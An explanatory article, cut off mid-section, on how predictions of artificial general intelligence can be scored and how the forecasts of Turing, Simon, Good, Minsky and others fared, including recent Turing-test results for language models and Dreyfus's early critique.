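# The track record of predictions of artificial general intelligence

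## What a forecast of AGI says and how it can be scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Since 1950, researchers, futurists and company leaders have predicted when AGI will arrive, with answers ranging from a few years to never. These predictions are called timeline forecasts. They are hard to judge because forecasters mean different things by AGI, often don't say how sure they are, and in many cases have named a year that hasn't come yet.

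### What counts as AGI

The idea of AGI is older than the term. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. He meant systems that rival the human brain and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper, independently coined the term in 2001. Predictions made before 1997 use other words, so anyone who grades them must first decide whether they were about AGI.

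Current definitions differ in how much the machine must do and whom it must outperform. In its charter, OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a test that could be checked against financial accounts: AGI exists only when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

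Other researchers start from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts tests designed for people to measure ten areas of ability, such as reasoning and memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57%. Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, and propose comparing each system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Machines could beat the median person on all ten faculties years before they beat 99% of people on all ten.

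*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools. This is a fair objection to using the term in a formal theory. For a forecast, it is enough to take the cruder approach of naming the tasks and the people the AI will be compared with.

Survey researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), their version of AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) says HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It excludes aspects of tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a juror. The wording dates from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), so respondents to surveys that use it answered the same question in different years. *Forecasting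 AI Progress* (2022) instead used HLMI to mean "human-level" machine intelligence, which required machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person in the job in 2019. A machine that did the remaining 10% badly could meet this definition without meeting the stricter one.

The predicted date of AGI depends on how AGI is defined. At one point in 2026, users of the online forecasting platform Metaculus expected the first "weakly general" AI system in September 2027 and the first "general" one in November 2030. By late 2026, the estimate for the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* had moved earlier, to April 2030.

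Two people who agree on what counts as AGI can also be forecasting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), separates technical capability from deployment in the economy and from social transformation. Capability exists once some system can do the work, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment means that businesses have built it into widely used products and routines. Transformation starts when productivity, employment or national security measurably change. When American factories electrified, two to four decades passed between first adoption and productivity gains across the sector. Software spreads faster than electric motors, so the same delay can't be assumed for AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until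 2045 may both turn out right. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds other events that people mean when they talk about timelines, including a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change what happens.

The RAND report itself slips on this distinction. It describes "full automation of labor", the second target in the survey by Grace and colleagues, as something that requires economic deployment. The survey told respondents the opposite, for both targets: "Think feasibility, not adoption". So when the survey's even-odds dates came out at 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, both were dates for capability. (Some respondents may have read adoption into the question anyway, as Grace and colleagues concede.)

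### Dates, probabilities and conditions

The simplest kind of forecast gives only a year, such as "AGI in 2045." The speaker might mean the most likely year, or the year by which AGI will very likely have arrived, and a critic has to choose one meaning to score the forecast.

A probability distribution spreads the forecast over many years, such as a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Grace and colleagues collected answers in roughly this form, with each respondent giving three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each set of three and averaged the curves. "2047" is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. The same curve gives a 10% chance by 2027, which the summary "experts predict 2047" omits.

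Some forecasts apply only if a condition is met. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will more likely than not arrive in 2027, provided there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If the laboratories do slow down substantially, as Lifland and colleagues urge in the same post, the 2027 forecast can't be scored as right or wrong.

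A claim of possibility, such as "machines will one day match us", has no deadline, so no passing year counts against it. A claim of impossibility, such as "no machine will ever write a good novel", would be disproved if a machine wrote one, but no amount of waiting can confirm it.

### What scoring needs

To score a forecast, a judge needs a stated criterion, a deadline and a known outcome. Old forecasts often lack a clear criterion. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts of ten years or more that could show how accurate such exercises tend to be, and found it difficult to learn much from them. Some were precise enough to score, such as a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. But a 1964 forecast predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a machine that could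 only do well on IQ tests, or only play chess at champion level, would count. If chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. On most other readings, it failed.

Scoring forecasts also depends on how confident the forecaster was. Muehlhauser gives the example of a person whose predictions come true half the time. That record is excellent if the person claimed 50% confidence and poor if they claimed 90%. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

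The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster says "80% chance of rain" on five days, and it rains on four of them. Each rainy day scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the dry day scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.16. A forecaster who said 50% every day would average 0.25. One who said 100% every day would score 0 on each rainy day and 1 on the dry day, for an average of 0.20. The first forecaster was calibrated and had the best score of the three over these five days.

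A good score can mean little if the questions were easy. Muehlhauser points out that forecasters who stick to sports or weather, where data are plentiful, may score better than people at least as skilled who forecast rare disasters. Comparing scores with a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of the existing trend, corrects for this, but old long-range forecasts seldom include one.

### Why AGI forecasts are hard to score

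A resolved question is a forecasting question whose answer is now known. Sarma and colleagues write that there are none for AGI because it is a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody has a record of accuracy in predicting it. Even if AGI arrived, it would provide only one outcome, and measuring calibration takes many. If HLMI arrives in 2027, the 10% that Grace and colleagues reported will look low, but events with a 10% chance do happen. If it has not arrived by then, forecasts of 10% and 1% will both look reasonable.

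Scores taken before AGI arrives can also mislead, because they favor whoever gave it the lowest probability. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, describes a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. On average it takes 50 years to happen, and until then people who say 0% have the better record. Under Brier scoring, after 49 years without the catastrophe, the 0% forecaster has no penalty, while the 2% forecaster, whose probability is correct, has a total penalty of about 0.02. If the catastrophe happens in year 50, it adds penalties of 1 and 0.96, bringing the totals to 1.00 and 0.98. The better forecaster is behind for 49 years and finishes ahead by only 0.02.

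Someone also has to decide whether a forecast of AGI came true. The same essay reports that Misha Yagudin, an experienced forecaster, knew of at least five ways to turn "human-level AGI" into a checkable question. A platform can write and apply its own rules, but people who meant something else by AGI need not accept the result. Questions about events related to AGI are much easier to settle. Metaculus had no trouble resolving whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI (OpenAI did not), because the question was about a company's announcement.

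An obvious way around these problems is to trust people who have done well on questions that did resolve, including questions about AI. The usual candidates are superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. Muehlhauser notes that most of the forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the research program behind the book *Superforecasting*, looked one to six months ahead. Sarma and colleagues doubt that skill on short-term, well-specified questions carries over to a vague, long-range one, and they know of no empirical basis for weighting superforecasters against AI researchers. That seems right, but some skill may still carry over, and a forecaster who badly misjudges AI over two years gives us little reason to trust their forecasts over twenty.

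### Censoring

Suppose that in 1972 three people predict when AGI will arrive. One says in 20 years, another in 50 and the third in 100, which gives 1992, 2022 and 2072. At the end of 1992 there is no AGI, so the first prediction is too early, and the other two are not yet due. A reviewer who scores them then can accurately report that every checkable prediction was too early, although only one was checkable.

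The reviewer's report from 1992 would be the same whether AGI arrived in 2000, 2022 or 2072. Arrival in 2000 would mean that two of the three people had predicted it much too late. Arrival in 2022 would make the second person exactly right, and arrival in 2072 would make the third exactly right. Until AGI exists, the record has a bias called censoring, because the only dated predictions that can be scored are those that have failed, while those that are right or too late are still pending.

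A 100% failure rate among marked AGI predictions is therefore no evidence about whether forecasters as a group lean early. The count has to include pending predictions as well. In 1992 that gives one failure and two open cases, which is a much weaker result. If almost all the dates in a large and complete collection from 1972 fell before 1992, that would be real evidence of a lean.

Ordinary forecasting research has a milder version of the problem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts political and economic questions with horizons of up to 25 years. When he published in 2005, only a few of the 10-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so his "long-term" results mostly concern three to five years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) had scorable results for only 69 of 111 AI questions. The scored questions in both cases were weighted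 toward the short term, but they could have come out either way by their deadlines, so they were not bound to show failure.

### Selection effects

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when some predictions are more likely than others to be made, published or remembered. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 10 expect AGI within 20 years and 90 expect it much later or have no idea. The 10 write articles and give interviews. Most of the 90 say nothing, because a distant or unknown date is hardly news. A historian who collects the articles will conclude that the field expected AGI within 20 years.

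Surveys can go wrong in the same way. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a well-known one in 2012 and 2013. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 72 of their 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, while only 29 came from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, and that the conference group was the most likely to reply. People who choose to work on AGI may well expect it sooner than their colleagues do. Choosing forecasters with good track records does not remove the problem. The essay on hurdles notes that Samotsvety expected more far-reaching change from AI than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute chose for its study, although both groups included good short-term forecasters.

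Selection also affects which forecasts are scored and which are later cited. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reviewing its staff's predictions, warned that the scored ones were not necessarily representative of the rest and that people typically scored their own predictions. Writers who cite old forecasts choose them even less carefully. Muehlhauser found that they list a few that fit their view of long-range forecasting, either ones that look prescient if they think it works or ones that failed badly if they think it hopeless.

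The two biases can compound in forecasts of AGI. If forecasts of near dates are more likely to be published, and are also the first that can be scored, then the scored forecasts will mostly be the ones from each decade that predicted AGI soonest, and all of them will have been wrong.

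## What the first AI researchers predicted, 1950 to 1970

Writers who want to show that AI forecasts fail usually quote a few sentences from the 1950s and 1960s, often without their original conditions and hedges. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the originals and read them in context. He came to think that AI hype did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how extreme some of the best-known predictions were.

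### Turing's forecast for 2000

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one human and one machine, and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Random guessing is right 50% of the time, so a machine that fooled three interrogators in ten would meet this standard while still being distinguishable from a person.

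This was not a forecast of AGI. Turing hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", but he gave no date. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Nobody can clearly judge that prediction right or wrong.

Turing admitted he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his view and offered a rough calculation instead. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing favored the low end, thought most of it held visual impressions, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹. That was roughly 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer of the time, which held about 165,000.

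Turing thought engineers would be able to build the necessary machine, and that the main problem was writing the program. At his own pace of a thousand digits a day, sixty people working steadily for fifty years could produce about 10⁹ digits (60 × 50 × roughly 330 days × 1,000), if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a simple program modeled on a child's mind and then teaching it.

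In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, Turing gave a much later date for a harder test. He said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes the discussion in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, and therefore calls it a myth that he expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. That goes a little far, because Turing did make a forecast for about 2000 in his 1950 paper, but only for five minutes of chat with an average interrogator. People who retell the forecast often leave out those conditions.

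### How the Turing test came out

Machines reached Turing's 30% mark by 2023, about 23 years late. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that some versions of GPT-4 reached it, depending on their instructions, and that with one set of instructions the model passed as human in 49.7% of 855 games. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) describes a randomized two-player experiment in which the interrogator talked to one witness and judged whether it was human, whereas the interrogator in Turing's game compares two witnesses.

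Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-player version. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from a website that pays research participants, and randomly assigned them to be interrogators or human witnesses. Each interrogator chatted for five minutes on a split screen with a human witness and an AI system, knowing that one was a machine, and then judged which was the human. Some of the systems received only a short instruction saying they were in a Turing test. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang.

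The study appeared in a scientific journal in May 2026 with a replication. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new participants and extended the conversations to fifteen minutes. The table shows how often interrogators picked each system as the human.

| System | 5 minutes, with persona | 5 minutes, no persona | 15 minutes |
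|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 59% (persona) |
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56% (persona) |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | not applicable | 23% | 17% |

The persona matters a great deal if passing means that interrogators do no better than chance, but much less for Turing's own forecast that they would be right no more than 70% of the time. Without the persona, interrogators facing GPT-4.5 were right 64% of the time. Turing would not have objected to the machine playing a character, since he said in 1952 that it could use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like".

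Turing's estimate of the storage needed was further off than his date. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Even at one bit each, storing them would take about 400 times the capacity he named. His advice about method held up better, since developers train models like this on huge amounts of text instead of writing their answers line by line.

Some researchers think the experiments are too easy. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) calls for longer conversations, with voice and video, and cites ten tests in which interrogators correctly identified ChatGPT-4 as the machine nine times. The fifteen-minute replication partly answers this objection, because LLaMa did exactly as well in conversations three times as long.

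Software is also better than people at spotting the machines. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) asked various programs to pick the human conversation in each of 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute experiments. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right 89% of the time. The human interrogators had been right in 69% of the pairs without a persona and only 40% of those with one. The machines' conversations therefore contain detectable signs of their origin, but Turing's forecast was about average interrogators, who often missed those signs.

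A system could pass the test without having the kind of ability Turing cared about, and still be far from AGI. In the 2023 experiments, ELIZA, which follows simple hand-written rules, did better than GPT-3.5. Interrogators in the later study tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

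Turing's 1952 forecast, by contrast, was too pessimistic. He said it would be "at least 100 years", meaning 2052 or later, before a machine stood a chance in a conversation where people could ask what they liked. A machine that people choose as the human 73% of the time in such a conversation surely meets that standard, so he was off by at least 27 years, unless he had much longer or more expert questioning in mind.

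### Dartmouth and the chess champion

The field got its name from a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote it in 1955 to raise money for two months of work by ten people. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They also thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of the problems involved over the summer. The proposal was optimistic, but it set no date for human-level machines. According to Muehlhauser, McCarthy said at a 2006 conference that the workshop fell short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

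The next year, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made predictions with specific dates. Both were pioneers of symbolic AI, the early approach in which programs manipulate symbols by rules that people wrote. Simon presented the predictions on November 14, 1957, in an after-dinner address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, later published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). People usually attribute them to Simon, but the published abstract describes the content as joint work.

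The talk's most famous prediction was that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. According to AGIRecord, a website that collects AGI predictions, the strongest programs of 1968 still played well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, so the forecast was about thirty years late, and the work took forty years when Simon had allowed ten. (Strictly, Deep Blue won a match and never held the title. The championship remained a contest between people, so a very literal judge could invoke the exception about the rules.)

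Simon also said that within ten years a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He did not say which critics or how many, and it is hard to name a year in which that came true.

Even this well-documented forecast has been misremembered. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes the recollection of a chess expert who laughed at the prediction when it was new. The expert places it in 1956, in Simon's inaugural address as president of the society. The error is minor, but it moves the ten-year deadline by a year.

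The chess forecast is relevant to general intelligence because several of these researchers thought chess was much more than a game. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the period by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recall a faith among young AI scientists that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intellect. On that view, a computer chess champion in 1967 would have meant that general intelligence was close behind. Deep Blue later showed that a machine could play chess at champion level without having general intelligence.

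In the same talk, Simon claimed more broadly that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in "a visible future" the problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This describes something like AGI, but Simon gave no deadline. Muehlhauser infers from the ten-year predictions around it that Simon probably meant the next few decades. That reading is sensible, but a critic who says the prediction missed its date is relying on a date that Simon didn't state.

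### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This is among the most quoted early AI forecasts, and it is usually quoted as a single sentence.

The sentence comes from a discussion of which jobs people would still have in 1980. Simon based his answer on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it. Suppose a machine can do the work of ten clerks or of two ditch-diggers. It is better than a person at both jobs, but while machines are scarce it makes more sense to use them as clerks and leave the digging to people. Simon expected people to keep their greatest relative advantage in some manual work, in operating equipment such as earth-movers, in some kinds of problem solving, and in services where customers want face-to-face contact. He thought people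 would do somewhat less of an organization's daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that did it.

Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't so clear Simon was talking about HLMI at all. He has a point if HLMI is defined as in the surveys, where machines must do every task both better and more cheaply than people. But Simon made two separate claims: "technologically", machines would be capable of any work, and "economically", people would keep some of it. Both can be true, because under the principle of comparative advantage people can keep some work even if machines are better at all of it. The full passage therefore makes Simon's picture of society in 1980 much milder than the quotation suggests, with most people apparently still employed, but his forecast of what machines could do is just as bold.

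That forecast failed. Daniel Crevier, an AI historian whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine "seemed no closer than at the end of the 1960s". Simon's deadline passed 46 years ago, and machines still cannot do all the work that people do.

### Good's moving dates

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good published more predicted dates than anyone else in this group, and he gave margins of error for some of them. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989.

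Good's guess applied only if someone built such a brain in the next hundred years, which he thought was "odds on", meaning more likely than not. If "odds on" meant 60%, for example, he was leaving a 40% chance that there would be no artificial brain before 2059. A summary such as "Good predicted AI by 1979" omits this condition.

Good saw the enormous number of neurons in the human cortex as a reason to doubt quick success. But he expected electronic parts to run perhaps a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and he thought intelligent designers would waste far less effort than evolution had. Once a good enough machine existed, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human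 race.

Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine and ask it to design its successor. "For what it is worth", he guessed a single year for all this, 1978, and a cost of 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

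Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving people with machines that were "merely fantastically useful". These would retrieve information, translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of their work would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. But he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was "c. 1994 ± 10", or 1984 to 2004.

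All of these dates have passed without the machine Good described. The forecasts were for slightly different things, since a useful artificial brain is less than an ultraintelligent machine, but they can fairly be compared because in 1959 Good expected only a very short gap between the two. Over the 11 years between his first and last forecasts, his central date moved 15 years later, from 1979 to 1994, so he was revising his view as the evidence came in, but too slowly.

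### Minsky and the *Life* quotation

Marvin Minsky, one of the four who proposed the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1961, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was 33 at the time and died in 2016, before this had happened. He wrote only that machines "may" surpass us, so the statement is hard to count as a failed forecast.

Minsky's 1967 statement is less guarded. He wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. In 1997 a machine had just beaten the world chess champion, but large parts of intellectual life were still beyond machines. Minsky was wrong, and this is the quotation to use as evidence of his optimism.

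Many writers prefer to cite a more spectacular prediction. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978, there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months of reaching that level it would be a genius.

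According to Crevier, Minsky vehemently denied making the statement as soon as he saw it in print, and issued a letter denouncing the article. McCorduck also describes a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up".

Other people in the story had similar complaints. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many direct quotations in the article were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach described Shakey hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said the team was changing computers throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything to Darrach. The article also misspells the robot's name as "Shaky" and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It describes the robot as capable of exploring the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but Crevier writes that it could barely negotiate a straight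 corridor.

The evidence that Minsky did make the remark is weaker. Darrach presented it as a direct quotation from a conversation with Minsky, who had published a confident forecast of his own three years earlier. Minsky also had an obvious reason to disown the remark. His later account of his views in 1970 is hard to check. He said he had agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent system might take "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that view is from 1981. Muehlhauser also didn't have the rebuttal letter, and asks in his study whether anyone still has a copy.

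The misspelled names show only that Darrach was careless. Raphael's testimony about invented quotations in the same article matters more, as does the timing of Minsky's denial, which came years before the forecast could fail. Nobody can now prove what Minsky said, but a quotation this doubtful shouldn't be used as evidence of what he believed.

Darrach's article, if reliable, is evidence of both Minsky's optimism and the doubts of people around him. Darrach wrote that other AI researchers found Minsky's timetable somewhat wishful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark. He added that many computer scientists dismissed talk of machine autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla".

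### Ranges of up to 500 years

Cautious statements from the period get much less attention. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider published "Man-Computer Symbiosis", a widely read paper on how people and computers might work as partners. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Licklider wrote that this would leave five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

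His range is for how long the partnership would remain useful before machines could manage alone. If development took five years from 1960, machines would reach that point between 1975 and 2465. A forecast this wide is almost impossible to get wrong, but it seems to reflect what anyone knew in 1960 better than the precise dates his contemporaries gave.

McCarthy's version is better known. He said that progress would need conceptual breakthroughs and would require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. He believed it would take "five to 500 years". The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for this is a 1977 article. According to a 1978 article, McCarthy gave the same range for domestic robots.

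The line dates from 1977, after a decade of disappointments in the field, yet writers sometimes use it to show that the founders were careful all along. Indirect evidence suggests that McCarthy was less cautious earlier. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, when McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 he aimed to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, a goal Moravec called "then-plausible". From this and McCarthy's own remark about Dartmouth, Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy was about as optimistic as Simon and Minsky in the early years.

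### How common the optimism was

When Turing published his forecast, few people shared his view. Proudfoot describes him as almost a lone voice on the side of the machines. Good recalled in 1962 that, at the time of the forecast, most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible.

Optimism was stronger inside the new field after 1956, but the written record of it is small. The dated or nearly dated forecasts come mainly from Simon, Good and Minsky, and Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon human-level machines might arrive. This omission is hard to interpret. A selection effect may make the field look more optimistic than it was, but Moravec's account of the Stanford project suggests that some hopes were never published as predictions.

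At least one founder was openly doubtful. Shannon, who had helped write the Dartmouth proposal, said in 1961 that computers were bad at pattern recognition, judgment and insight, and that efficient machines for such problems might need a different kind of design. Two years later he thought the point at which machines would become smarter than people and take over was "a long way in the future" and might never come.

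Shannon also described a chart on which his friend Ed Moore had arranged computer scientists by how far they thought computers resembled brains or could think. At one end were those who saw a computer as a glorified slide rule, and at the other were those who thought machines were already close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon slightly on the believers' side of center, despite Shannon's doubts about the timetable.

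The optimists did not persuade everyone who heard them in person. At the 1961 panel where Shannon spoke, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, gave a skeptical lecture. McCarthy called Pierce's general picture "almost completely false". Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas with more memory. He offered to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read print faster than a person. Pierce replied that these were "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

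In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, writing from outside the field, attacked the forecasts at length in a report for RAND. When researchers were first surveyed, in 1972, only about a quarter expected human-level machines within 20 years, though they may have been more confident earlier.

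## How critics and reviewers judged the early predictions

Between 1961 and 1984, several critics tried to judge whether AI was living up to its founders' forecasts. They included a librarian, a philosopher, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, a British expert on fluid dynamics and, eventually, AI researchers themselves. For most of this period the deadlines for the boldest forecasts had not yet passed, so the critics looked at how the research was going and why it had stalled. Some also made predictions of their own, which can now be checked too.

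The librarian Mortimer Taube's 1961 book was one of the earliest critiques. He argued from Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic that machines can't be intelligent. He also argued that because the elements of two languages don't match one to one, translation takes intuition, which computers lack. Muehlhauser, who read the early critics to see whether they would have persuaded him at the time, stopped reading Taube's book after four chapters. To him, Taube seemed to argue that machine learning was impossible and then admit that some programs already learned to play games. Taube was right that languages don't match word for word, but he gave little reason to think that computers could never handle this.

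### Dreyfus on success and stalling

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote the best-known critique. His brother Stuart was a computer specialist at RAND, a research organization in California. RAND hired Hubert to evaluate its new AI program, which Newell and Simon headed (Brey 2001). He gave a talk there in August 1964, and the written version followed in December 1965.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared Simon's 1957 predictions with the results up to then in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He thought the field repeatedly had early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulty.

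The success in games was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which beat a former Connecticut champion. Chess programs did worse, though one at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board in 1956. Dreyfus wrote that nine years later the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played poorly on a full board. The chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960.

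In problem solving, the same three researchers wrote a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work on the foundations of mathematics. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, could solve puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. But in December 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organizing such programs were still unsolved to some extent, and Dreyfus knew of no progress since then.

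Dreyfus thought the clearest failure was in translation, which had also had the earliest success. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard produced a mechanical dictionary, which replaced words one at a time. Over the next ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million on research, but programs still could not reliably choose the right word from its context.

Pattern recognition fits Dreyfus's account less well, as he partly admitted, because it never had an easy early success. Programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and recognize hand-printed letters, but most depended on features a person had chosen.

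Dreyfus also found forecasts that had already failed. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved geometry theorems, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. In 1957 Edwin Reifler expected a device within about two years that could read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a critic of such claims, reported estimates that a reliable print reader was five years away. In 1963 Oettinger could foresee only machines for very uniform text, such as ordinary typing. Dreyfus judged these forecasts fairly, but his list is skewed toward failures because he was collecting unfulfilled prophecies, as he said Bar-Hillel liked to do.

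Dreyfus thought researchers were misreading their early successes. Two of them had defined progress as movement toward the ultimate goal. He replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could have claimed progress toward the moon. People now call this mistake the first-step fallacy. The phrase isn't in the 1965 report, but a 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, used it for the belief that once a simple program works, a useful intelligent machine will follow. Bar-Hillel had already described the same error in translation, where people quickly solved many problems and thought they were nearly done, though the few left were by far the hardest.

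The fallacy is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extrapolate from demonstrations, but it doesn't show whether a given method will fall short of the goal. Dreyfus saw this and asked whether AI could keep advancing, with each step harder than the last, or faced a gap that its methods could not cross.

### The abilities Dreyfus thought machines lacked

To show that there was a gap, Dreyfus described three things that people do and that, in his view, programs could not.

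One was fringe consciousness, which means taking account of things without attending to them. Simon had published the comments of a chess player who began by noticing that an opposing rook was undefended. Dreyfus asked how the player had spotted it. By Newell, Shaw and Simon's own estimate, people consider fewer than 100 positions when they analyze a move, so the player can hardly have checked every piece and its possible defenders. Dreyfus thought that the look of the whole board had drawn the player's attention to the rook. The player then started "counting out" the possible moves one by one, which is how a program works throughout.

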